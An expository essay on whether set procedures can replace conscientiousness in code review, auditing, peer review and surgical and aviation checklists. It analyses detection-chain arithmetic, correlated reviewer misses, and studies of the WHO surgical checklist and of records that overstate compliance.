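# Whether procedure can substitute for conscientiousness in code review, auditing and peer review

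## What procedure and conscientiousness each contribute to checking

In many lines of work, people look for faults before anyone relies on the result. Programmers read each other's code, outside auditors examine companies' accounts, scientists referee each other's papers, and surgical teams and pilots run through safety checks before they start. An organisation can require people to follow set steps, or it can look for people who care about finding what is wrong. Most do some of both. People have long asked how far the steps can replace that care, and the question now applies to AI models too, because companies have begun to give them part of the checking.

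### Who checks what

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. According to Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, the author usually packages the change with a description, someone picks the reviewers, each reviewer reads and comments, and the reviewers then accept the change, reject it or send it back for rework. Unlike the Fagan inspection of the 1970s, a formal process built around a meeting, modern review has no strict guidelines, so each organisation makes its own rules. At the multinational software company in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), one or two teammates had to approve every change, and everyone had to review code at least once a week. A reviewer can give such approval after an hour's reading or a glance. Google openly allowed for this difference.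 According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), authors chose their own reviewers and could send simple changes to the less thorough ones.

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 1000* (2024) requires auditors to document their work and gather enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level, that the statements contain no material misstatement.

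Peer review has looser procedures. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few referees, usually unpaid researchers in the same field, who must each return a report and a recommendation on whether to publish it. Referees usually decide for themselves whether to rerun the analysis or look up the references.

Surgery and aviation use checklists. Teams following the World Health Organization's surgical checklist stop to confirm key safety steps before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before leaving the operating room (*Patient safety*, 2014). US airlines must give their crews an approved cockpit check procedure for each type of aircraft, and the crews must follow it. The regulation (eCFR) also requires the procedure to be designed so that crew members don't need to rely on memory. These checks differ from code review, auditing and peer review because whoever wrote the list already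 knew what to look for. A pilot confirming the flap setting knows where the lever is and what the right answer looks like, whereas a code reviewer does not know whether there is a fault, let alone which line it is on.

### Care, procedure and competence

Procedure means the steps a checker has to follow, whether or not they want to find faults. Conscientiousness, which psychologists count among the five broad personality traits, is a lasting disposition to be careful, thorough and dutiful, even when nobody is looking. Motivated diligence is narrower, being the effort someone puts into a particular check because they want the fault found. Someone who is usually careless may check the dose of a child's medicine three times, while a conscientious reviewer may work through a dull code change without much caring whether it contains a bug.

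Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell how much procedure and conscientiousness each contribute to checking. Google kept an "experimental" section of its code where it did not enforce the normal review requirements, and *Software Engineering at Google* notes that engineers often asked for reviews there anyway. They may have been conscientious, worried about that particular piece of code, or used to having a reviewer.

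Regulators have tried to write care into the procedure itself. AS 1000 requires auditors to exercise "due professional care", which includes reasonable care, diligence and professional skepticism, an attitude that includes a questioning mind. Requiring that attitude is easier than getting auditors to adopt it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* notes that PCAOB inspections consistently raise concerns about how auditors apply due professional care.

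Competence, meaning the knowledge, skill and ability to do the assigned work, is a separate matter, and AS 1000 covers it in separate paragraphs. A junior auditor may read every line of a lease and not know that one clause changes how the company has to account for it, and more care would not help. PCAOB staff likewise remind audit firms that effective skepticism needs industry expertise and knowledge of the particular company.

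Radiology has some evidence on how these failures divide. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts a 1992 classification of 182 cases from problem-case conferences at a US teaching hospital. Missed abnormalities and faulty reasoning were the most common categories, while complacency, lack of knowledge and poor communication were each less common. In both the complacency and the lack-of-knowledge errors, the radiologist had seen the finding but attributed it to the wrong cause. The small share for complacency may understate carelessness, because a missed abnormality can also come from haste and the classification does not record whether it did. Still, the distinction between ignorance and carelessness matters for judging procedures. A checklist of the ten most common security bugs gives a reviewer knowledge, so if detection improves, the list may have made up for ignorance without reducing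 carelessness.

### Detection as a chain

The standard definition of audit quality, which Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng quote from DeAngelo (1981) in *Measuring Audit Quality*, is the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Discovery can be split into three stages, which makes four with reporting. The checker carries out the step, looks in the right place, recognises the fault, and then reports it and acts. The chance that a fault is caught and dealt with is the product of each stage's probability, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

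Suppose the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. (The figures are invented.) Then

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.34

Two in three faults get through even though no link is very weak. The share of faults caught would rise only to 0.38 if checkers never skipped the step, or if they always reported what they recognised. It would rise to 0.49 with perfect search and 0.57 with perfect recognition. If every link except recognition were perfect, the share would be 0.60, and more reminders, coverage or paperwork could not raise it further.

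Different kinds of procedure pull on different links:

- Reminders work on carrying out the step. So does a required record, provided that it is truthful. Recorded compliance, the share of required steps that the paperwork shows as done, can run well above observed compliance, the share that an independent observer or a recording shows as done.
- Instructions on where to look, and rules that every file or account must have a reader, work on the search.
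- Recognition is the hardest to reach by procedure. A list can describe what a known kind of fault looks like, and that helps with known kinds. For the rest it comes down to competence, plus the willingness to keep thinking about something that seems slightly off.
- Assigned responsibility, meaning that one named checker answers for the result and has the authority to act on it, works mainly on reporting and acting.

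Consequences such as pay, penalties or re-checking are harder to classify. They act through the checker's effort, so they could improve every link, but they could also just produce better-looking records. Improving one link can also weaken another. A reviewer who must open all forty files in a change has less time for each, so a coverage rule may improve the search but worsen recognition.

Researchers can measure which link breaks most often, at least for the middle of the chain. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest films for lung nodules. If the radiologist never fixated a missed nodule, they counted a search error. If the gaze rested within 2.8 degrees of it for under 600 milliseconds, they counted a recognition error. If it stayed longer, they counted a decision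 error, meaning the radiologist had noticed something and judged it wrongly. About 30% of errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. The last two both belong to the recognition link in the four-link chain, so that link accounts for about 70% of the errors. A rule forcing radiologists to look at every part of the film could have prevented at most about 30% of the misses.

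That split does not hold for every task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in a virtual fly-through of the colon, there were almost no search errors and most misses were recognition errors, while for tiny calcium deposits in three-dimensional breast images, errors were split evenly between search and recognition. So a coverage rule that is nearly useless for one task may be worth having for another, even within one profession.

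### Adding more checkers

Another thing an organisation can do by rule is to require more checkers, which asks nobody to care more than before. If one checker finds a given fault with probability p, that checker misses it with probability 1 − p. If k checkers miss independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and five checkers this comes to 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Five mediocre checkers look like one very good one.

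The problem is the assumption that checkers find faults independently. Suppose that no checker has the knowledge to see 40% of the faults, and that each checker finds any one of the others with probability 0.5. The average p is still 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so a single checker's results look the same as before, but five checkers together now find only 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5), or 58%, of the faults.

| Number of checkers | Every fault has p = 0.3 | 40% invisible, the rest p = 0.5 |
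|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

Any spread in difficulty has some of this effect, because checkers find the easy faults several times over and keep missing the hard ones. Software researchers have formalized this idea. In *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), each fault has its own difficulty for each technique, and a technique's effectiveness (the ratio of defects found to defects present) is one minus the average difficulty. The survey calls it coarse to infer the difficulty of particular faults from that average.

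A second look at the same material can reveal what the average hides. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, had volunteers hunt for a letter T among Ls in 300 displays, half of which contained a T, and showed each display twice. Call the share of targets missed the first time P1, the share missed the second time P2, and the share missed both times P12. If misses are random, P12 should equal P1 × P2. If the same targets defeat the searcher every time, it should equal the smaller of P1 and P2. In between, the share of targets that the searcher cannot find at all is

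d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

The same arithmetic works on two checkers in the invented example. Each misses 70% of the faults. Both miss 55%, which is the 40% that nobody can see plus a quarter of the remaining 60%. That gives d = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4, which matches the 40% that nobody can see.

In the letter experiment, d did not differ significantly from zero. The misses were almost purely random, and for such misses a second look helps about as much as the simple formula predicts. But the letters were plain white on a grey background, and recognising a T takes no special knowledge. Faults that do take special knowledge to recognise are much more likely to follow the pattern in the right-hand column of the table.

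*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found shared failures in software written by AI agents. It tested the old engineering idea that programs written separately to one specification will fail on different inputs and so can compensate for each other's errors. The programs failed together in 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Varying the agent, the model or the programming language did not automatically make the failures differ. Writing a program differs from checking one, so the result does not transfer directly, but it is a reason to distrust the 83% figure whenever the checkers resemble each other.

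The formula also assumes that p stays fixed as k grows, but reviewers may read less closely when they know others are reading too. If p drops from 0.3 to 0.1 for each of five reviewers, together they find 41% of errors, even if their misses are independent. That is not much more than the 30% that one reviewer would find if he or she believed nobody else would look.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

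Someone who says that procedure can substitute for conscientiousness might mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that procedure raises the average result. Suppose careful reviewers find 50% of faults and careless ones find 20%, and a new checklist raises those rates to 60% and 30%. Both groups improve, but the gap between them is still 30 percentage points, so the reviewer's care matters as much as before. A trial that compares the average with and without the checklist can establish only that the average rose.

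A stronger claim is that procedure shrinks the gap between careful and careless checkers, as a checklist would if it took the same two groups to 50% and 45%. To show this, researchers have to measure how careful people are beforehand and then see whether the careless gain more. They also have to report both groups' results, because the gap can also shrink when careful reviewers do worse. If filling in forms took up the careful reviewers' time and brought them down to 25%, the gap would be just five points, but the checking would be worse.

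The strongest claim is that procedure still works when the checkers do not care at all, and it does not follow from the other two. A reminder helps a careless reviewer, who forgets things but would be pleased to find a bug, while an indifferent reviewer ticks the box without checking. People who volunteer for experiments, or who know a researcher is watching, mostly want to do well, which may be part of the reason a procedure succeeds with them. A fair test needs checkers who gain nothing from finding the fault and who believe nobody is observing them.

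### Measuring whether checking works

The clearest measurement comes from the seeded-error test, in which researchers plant known faults in the material and calculate the share that checkers find, called the detection rate. Li and colleagues' letter search is a small-scale version, since the experimenters knew where every T was.

An error rate can mislead if we don't know how many faults were present. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites an error rate of 33% on films known to contain an abnormality and about 4% in ordinary practice, where most films are normal. The same radiologist could have both rates. If 12% of films had an abnormality, and the radiologist missed a third of those and made no other mistakes, the overall error rate would be 4%.

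Seeded tests have their own weaknesses. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, checkers often know they are being tested, and faults are usually far more common than in real work (half of the letter displays had a target). In the same radiology review, error rates in academic settings range from 13% to 90%, depending on the experimental conditions and what counts as an error. A seeded test is therefore better for comparing two procedures on the same material than for predicting how many faults a hospital or software team will catch.

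Outcome studies count what happens afterwards, such as complications after surgery, bugs in released software, and accounts that a company later has to correct. Their appeal is that they measure what people care about. But the number of faults that escape also depends on how many there were to begin with. If a software team introduces 100 bugs and catches 34, it releases 66. If another team introduces 60 and catches 10, it releases only 50 and looks better, although its checking is much worse. In auditing, somebody else also has to discover the failure before a researcher can count it. Rajgopal and colleagues collected allegations against auditors from SEC enforcement releases and shareholder lawsuits. A measure like that treats an audit that missed a fraud as a good audit if nobody ever uncovered the fraud.

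A new procedure is also seldom introduced alone, so its own effect is hard to isolate. WHO's explanation for the better results that followed its surgical checklist includes the list itself, the formal pauses, a push to adopt technology, and improved teamwork. A disappointing result can be just as hard to interpret. When a study found no fall in deaths or complications after Ontario made the checklist mandatory, WHO objected that the researchers did not know how often surgical teams had used it. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the checklist was ineffective or the teams didn't use it.

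## Checklists as reminders in surgery and aviation

At its simplest, a procedure reminds people of a step they know and mean to carry out. Pilots have relied on checklists since the 1930s. Surgical teams widely adopted them after 2008, and researchers have since compared deaths and complications with and without them.

### How a checklist guards against forgetting

People who have done a job hundreds of times stop deciding on each step, because finishing one prompts the next. This frees their attention for harder things, but they don't notice when they skip a step. Interruptions make skipping more likely. A nurse who stops to answer a question may resume one step too far along, and her clear memory of giving the antibiotic may come from the previous operation. Conscientiousness is little protection, since she has no reason to go back and do something she believes she has done.

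*Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* (Kwong, Cole and colleagues, 2025) describes checklists as memory aids that offset fatigue, stress and distraction. It traces their wide use to a crash in 1935. Two expert pilots took off in the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, without releasing the gust lock, which holds an aircraft's control surfaces still while it is parked. They could not move the tail elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, and both died. Boeing then wrote checklists for its pilots.

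According to Atul Gawande, the surgeon who later led WHO's checklist programme, test pilots went on to fly the plane 1.8 million miles without another incident. That is weak evidence for the checklists, because the later pilots presumably knew what had killed the first crew. But the crash is a good example of an error that a checklist suits, because the pilots were skilled, they had every reason to want the lock off, and releasing it was a simple step.

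Airline crews often run a checklist by challenge and response. They set up the aircraft from memory, and then one pilot reads out an item, such as the fuel pumps. The other looks at the switches and states their position, and the first moves on only when the answer is right. The written list keeps their place if a radio call interrupts them, and having to state a position makes it harder to say yes out of habit. The method still depends on the second pilot looking, because someone who has found the pumps switched on a thousand times can give the right answer without checking.

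Crews run these lists at fixed points, before steps they cannot easily undo. A forgotten gust lock, for example, is easy to remove on the ground, but taking off with it engaged can be fatal.

A pause prevents more omissions for teams that forget steps more often. If a pause catches 90% of lapses, a team that would forget a step in one of every five operations avoids 18 omissions per 100 operations, while a team that would forget it in one of every hundred avoids about one.

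### The three pauses in the WHO checklist

WHO's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, set them out:

- **Sign in**, before anaesthesia. At least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm the patient's identity, consent and operation, the mark on the skin, any allergy, and a working pulse oximeter (which measures oxygen in the blood). They also confirm that they have prepared for a difficult airway or heavy bleeding.
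- **Time out**, before the first incision. Everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient and the site again. The surgeon, the anaesthesia staff and the nurses each say what they expect to be difficult. The team also confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, if the operation calls for them, and that the right scans are on display.
- **Sign out**, before the patient leaves the room. A nurse goes through the name of the operation, the needle, sponge and instrument counts, the labels on specimens and any equipment problems. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

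Each pause in a surgical checklist comes just before mistakes become harder to correct. An anaesthetised patient cannot say which knee hurts, and antibiotics given after the incision may be too late to prevent an infection.

The best time to raise a checklist item is not always obvious. For *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*, Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023) interviewed 51 surgical staff and administrators in five rich countries. A team in New Zealand had moved the question about blood loss to the time out, when the surgeon was more likely to join in and would have a better estimate. A British anaesthetist's team had moved it earlier, to a meeting before each case, because matching blood for a transfusion takes at least an hour.

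### Results from the pilot, Norway and the simulator

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had non-cardiac surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had such surgery afterwards. Major complications in hospital fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

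The researchers also tracked six safety steps, which gives some idea of how much of this came from remembering. Before the checklist, teams did all six for 34% of patients, and afterwards for 57%. Correct use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%. Earlier studies, which Haynes and colleagues cite, found that this measure alone cuts infections at the site of the operation by 33% to 88%. Call that reduction e. If the patients who missed their antibiotics were otherwise like the rest, the improvement should have multiplied the infection rate by

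(1 − 0.83e) / (1 − 0.56e)

Giving antibiotics to more patients would be expected to cut infections by between 11% and 47%. The infection rate fell by 45%, from 6.2% to 3.4%, so antibiotics could explain the whole drop only if they work about as well as the most favourable studies found. Better memory was only one reason more patients got them. Three hospitals had to change where staff gave the drugs, and the checklist encouraged giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were frequent.

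At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% after it adopted the checklist, although teams did all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after. This is hard to explain if the checklist works as a reminder. The introductions and briefings, which were not among the six steps, may have helped. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Having an observer in the room made no difference to the overall result, but teams without one may still have known that their hospital was taking part.

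The pilot had no comparison group, so anything else that changed during those months could have contributed. To address this, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stepped-wedge trial. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist in random order, three to four weeks apart. With this design, researchers can check for a general trend in the specialties that have not yet started.

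Complications occurred in 19.9% of the 2,212 operations before the checklist was introduced and in 12.4% of the 3,083 after. The paper's headline figure of 11.5% covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts, which implies a rate of about 15% for the other 820, in which the team did part of the checklist or none. So patients who did not get the full checklist also did better than patients had before. Either partial use helps, or something else in those hospitals was improving too.

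The result remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for date, specialty and the patients' health. The odds of a complication were about twice as high without the checklist, although this analysis left out the 820 operations. Five specialties are very few units to randomise, and the researchers did not calculate how much patients within a specialty resembled one another. Omitting that calculation can make a result look more certain than it is. The fall in deaths, from 1.6% to 1.0%, could have been due to chance.

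Pneumonia, urinary infections and serious bleeding all fell by about half. No item on the WHO checklist deals with urinary infections, which again suggests that the reductions came from more than remembering particular steps. In a parallel study, the same group did not find the improvement in safety culture they had expected, although teams said they coped better with complex situations. The checklist therefore seems to have helped without first making people more safety-minded. Nothing suggests that these teams were indifferent, so the results do not show how it would have worked with staff who did not care.

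Pilots in an emergency take out a checklist, whereas surgical teams have usually relied on memory, according to Harvard's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises*. The best evidence that a checklist prevents omissions comes from simulated surgery. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 teams from three Boston-area hospitals through crises such as massive bleeding and cardiac arrest. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its scenarios with checklists and the rest from memory. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with checklists and 23% without, and every team did better with them, as HealthDay reported.

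The same teams worked with and without the checklist, so differences in skill or care between teams cannot explain the result. The gap between the best and worst teams probably narrowed too, since an average of 6% of steps missed leaves little room for a wide one. But the teams were in a simulator and knew that researchers were scoring them, and the trial measured completed steps rather than patient survival.

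### Why Ontario and South Carolina differ

Ontario was a harder test because it was not limited to hospitals that volunteered. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist, covering more than 215,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the data are consistent with anything from a one-fifth fall in the odds of death to a slight rise. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

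The organisers of South Carolina's voluntary programme invited every hospital in the state to complete twelve steps for introducing the checklist, and 14 did so. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), a study led by Haynes, compared deaths after inpatient surgery in those hospitals with deaths in the rest of the state, and reported 22% lower mortality in the 14 hospitals.

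The 22% figure is the difference between the 14 hospitals and the state's other 44, and part of it comes from a rise in deaths at the other 44. According to Mathias (2017), the death rate in the 14 hospitals fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, a drop of 16%. In the other 44, it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%.

The table compares death rates across the studies. In one of them, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues (2016) matched 29,250 patients from before a teaching hospital in Chile adopted the checklist with similar patients from afterwards.

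| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, high-income countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | −33% |
| Pilot, low- and middle-income countries | 2.1% | 1.0% | −52% |
| Norway | 1.6% | 1.0% | −38% |
| Ontario, all operations | 0.71% | 0.65% | −8% |
| Ontario, emergency operations | 4.51% | 4.12% | −9% |
| South Carolina, 14 programme hospitals | 3.38% | 2.84% | −16% |
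| South Carolina, 44 other hospitals | 3.50% | 3.71% | +6% |
| Chile, one hospital | 0.82% | 0.65% | −21% |

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this evidence. In a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Haynes and Gawande argued that the checklist saves lives around the world, while Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick thought there was too little evidence to be sure.

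**Statistical power.** Urbach and colleagues say that a lack of power cannot explain why they failed to reproduce the large effects of earlier studies. They are right about large effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each period needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

operations. If the checklist had cut Ontario's deaths by the same proportion as in the pilot, about 8,000 operations in each period would have been enough, and the study had more than 100,000. To detect a fall from 0.71% to 0.65%, though, it would have needed about 290,000. So Ontario's data rule out a halving of deaths but say little about whether the checklist prevents one death in ten. A true reduction of around 15% would fit both Ontario's interval and the drop in South Carolina's 14 hospitals.

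The checklist may have had little effect in Ontario because surgical teams already did most of what was on it, in which case f was small and the pause had few omissions to catch. Urbach and colleagues did not measure how often teams omitted steps. The patients' low risk is a weaker explanation. About 61% were day cases and fewer than 1% died, and in the pilot, too, the fall in deaths was smaller in the high-income countries, where it could have been due to chance. But if low risk were hiding a large benefit, the benefit should have appeared among Ontario's emergency patients, whose death rate was six times as high. Their deaths fell by 9%, much the same as for everyone else.

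Surgery tends to get safer over time, which inflates the apparent benefit of a checklist in any before-and-after study. This bias is a serious problem for the Chilean result, because the patients span eight years and matching them on age or illness cannot remove the effect of other improvements during that time. It is less of a problem for the pilot, which took under a year. It cannot explain Ontario's disappointing result, because it would have made the checklist look better.

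Some evidence from Scotland suggests that background trends do not fully explain the fall in surgical deaths after hospitals adopted checklists. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues of hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014. Before the checklist, surgical death rates fell by 0.003 percentage points a year. They fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it and by 0.019 afterwards. Non-surgical patients showed no such improvement. But the checklist was introduced as part of a national safety programme, and the study cannot separate their effects.

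South Carolina's 14 hospitals volunteered for a twelve-step programme and finished it, while others did not. Before it began, their death rates were following the same trend as other hospitals', according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Death rate drops at 14 SC hospitals*, so they were probably not already improving faster. But a hospital ready to take on such a programme in 2010 may have been about to improve in other ways too, for instance under a new head of surgery. In a reply to the debate, the Australian surgeon Sean Mackay (2019) wrote that the teams who adopt such measures early and study them are probably the ones who need them least. In Ontario, hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited, which is a rough test of the effect of enthusiasm.

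Supporters of the checklist mostly attribute disappointing results to poor implementation. Turley and colleagues contrast South Carolina's sustained effort with Ontario's rapid rollout and "little organized implementation". A Canadian administrator told them that hospital managers had said, "You'll do it or else." One of the researchers worked at Ariadne Labs, the research centre that helped run the South Carolina programme.

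Ontario did not require formal team training, yet 97 of its 101 hospitals had used some special intervention or educational programme. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reported that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures. He had reason to, because Urbach and colleagues themselves mention a Dutch hospital that fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after making it mandatory.

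Poor implementation is therefore a plausible explanation, but Ontario's data cannot confirm it without reliable figures on checklist use. Gawande said after the South Carolina study that checklists can greatly reduce deaths but "won't if surgical teams treat them as just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017). If he is right, a checklist needs a team that wants it to work, which makes it harder to argue that procedure can replace care. Gillespie and Marshall (2015), in *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, reached a similar view from 35 studies. Teams were more likely to keep using a checklist when doctors led its introduction and staff helped adapt it.

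Most likely, checklists prevent omissions, as the simulator trial found, but this saves fewer lives in well-run hospitals than the pilot study suggested. It is unclear how much the outcome depends on a team's willingness to use the checklist, because none of these studies randomly assigned it to teams that did not want it.

### Known steps and unknown faults

A reminder works only if the step is known in advance and someone can quickly check it and correct it on the spot. Most items on the WHO checklist meet these conditions. Someone can look at the oximeter, read the label on a specimen or fetch a missing scan.

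Even a simple checklist item can fail when the answer depends on earlier work. A reminder to count surgical instruments gets the team to count, but it does not make the count accurate. In a study of instruments left inside patients, staff had wrongly believed the final count was correct in 88% of cases.

Checklists also grow out of past failures, and they can't cover mistakes that nobody has thought of yet. Boeing's pilots got their checklists after the crash, and a British anaesthetist told Turley and colleagues that his or her team added items as soon as it had an incident.

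A few of the WHO items are open-ended. At the time out, for example, the surgeon has to describe any critical or unexpected steps. The checklist can ensure that the conversation happens, but a surgeon who says "nothing special" has completed the item just as much as one who has thought hard about the patient.

Most of a code reviewer's or auditor's work is like that item. Suppose a checklist includes the question "Have you looked for ways an attacker could get in?" It helps a reviewer who had forgotten about security remember it. But one reviewer may then spend an hour tracing how the program handles a password, while another skims the file for a minute. Both can honestly answer yes, and a colleague who wanted to know whether to rely on the answer would have to redo much of the review.

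## Steps recorded as done but not done

A hospital usually checks whether a team carried out its checklist by looking at the form, which is easy. To learn what a team did, researchers need a camera or an observer in the room, or a flight recorder for a flight crew. Where researchers have measured both, recorded compliance has usually been much higher than observed compliance.

### Why staff tick steps they have not done

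Ticking a box is quicker than doing the step, which may mean interrupting a busy anaesthetist. The person filling in the form is also often a member of the team it describes. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, call this a flaw of hospital audits because that person may be under pressure to report good compliance.

In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), an Ontario surgeon said nurses were biased towards marking the checklist complete because otherwise a manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead. An Ontario nurse, asked about monitoring, said "There are no consequences." Nurses therefore probably risked more by leaving a box blank than by ticking it falsely.

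Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in eight Canadian provinces in 2011. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it was not. One surgeon in British Columbia said a checklist counted as complete if the team had done some part of it. The researchers had invited 913 people, and those with complaints may have been keener to talk, so the interviews are better evidence of how false records arise than of how common such records are.

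A false tick can do more harm than a blank, because other people rely on it. *CORESS Feedback* (Corbett, 2025), a collection of cases that British surgeons reported in confidence, describes a ward where staff checked the resuscitation trolley every morning. They had ticked the pacing and defibrillation leads as present, but when a patient's heart stopped four days after valve surgery, the leads were missing, and it took much longer to restart the heart. Staff had found the check long and unnecessary, since usually nothing was wrong.

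In another of Corbett's cases, someone filled in the surgical checklist before the day's operations to save time, and recorded that the site was marked when nobody had marked it. The surgeon removed the wrong skin lesion, and the one she left turned out to be cancer.

### Records and video in Copenhagen

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared recorded and observed compliance for the same 45 gynaecological operations, all in one Copenhagen operating room equipped to record video and sound. The hospital's 28-item version of the WHO checklist appeared only on a computer screen, where the circulating nurse, who assists from outside the sterile area, ticked the items in the patient's electronic record. Researchers watched the videos and scored each item themselves.

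On average, the records showed 89% of items as complete, but the videos showed that 47% were. The researchers also measured engagement, the share of people in the room who had stopped other tasks and were paying attention.

| Part of the checklist | Operations with this part, record | Operations with this part, video | Items complete, record | Items complete, video | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
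| Sign in | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 86% |
| Time out | 100% | 100% | 95% | 47% | 77% |
| Sign out | 93% | 80% | 92% | 57% | 66% |

Teams held a time out in every operation but said fewer than half of its items aloud, so a hospital that checks only whether the time out took place would miss the omissions. Nurses recorded a sign out for 42 operations, but the videos showed a sign out in only 36, so at least six records describe one that never took place. The engagement figure for the sign in is probably too high, because people kept coming and going and the researchers measured engagement only during the first item.

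The gap between 89% and 47% overstates how much work the teams skipped. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff did check the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, but almost always silently, so the researchers scored those checks as missed. Teams also counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before they finished closing the wound. Only 15 of the 36 sign outs included the count. A sponge could still go missing after an early count.

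Spoken items make a fairer comparison because they can't be done silently. Nurses recorded team introductions at the time out in 43 operations, but the videos showed them in only 3. For the anaesthetist's review of what might go wrong, the figures were 40 and 10, and for the surgeon's, 41 and 31. The records overstated how often all three were done, though the gap was much smaller for the surgeon's review.

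Matching totals can hide how little a tick means. Nurses ticked the risk of aspiration (stomach contents getting into the lungs) in 31 operations, and teams discussed it in 30, which looks like an almost perfect record. But the record and the video agreed in only 26 of the 45 operations. If a is the number of operations in which the team discussed the risk and the nurse ticked it, the other 19 operations must satisfy

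(30 − a) + (31 − a) = 19

so a = 21. Nurses ticked the item in 21 of the 30 operations where the team had discussed it (70%), and in ten of the 15 where it had not (67%). With so few operations the percentages are rough, but the tick says almost nothing about whether the conversation took place.

The reason seems to be that nurses ticked items in blocks. For five sign-in items (aspiration, blood loss, antibiotics, the display of scans and the anaesthesia machine check), the nurse ticked all five in 31 operations and none in the other 14. On video, teams had discussed aspiration 30 times and blood loss twice. A nurse who fills in a form this way is not necessarily lying, because she may assume, often correctly, that the anaesthetist has dealt with the anaesthetist's items.

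These were mostly planned daytime operations in a single room, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Staff had agreed to the recording, which might have made them more careful, although the cameras had been there for nearly a year.

### Records and observation in other hospitals

Even on paper, a hospital's checklist compliance can vary widely depending on whether it counts forms present or forms fully completed. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues (2022) reviewed the charts from 103 operations at a Vienna hospital where the checklist was mandatory. The form was in the chart in 93% of cases, but every box was ticked in only 22%.

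Neither number shows what the teams did, since nobody watched them. A blank box may mean that the team skipped the step, or that it did the step and nobody ticked the box. Bekos and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that staff had ticked steps they had not done, but the Copenhagen videos make that hard to accept as a general rule.

More than 90% of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced a surgical checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues then had uninvolved staff at ten hospitals discreetly watch 854 operations (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). Before the incision, teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in at least 95% of cases, but they introduced themselves in 30% and discussed expected blood loss in 19%. The observers thought physicians took an active part in only 71% of cases.

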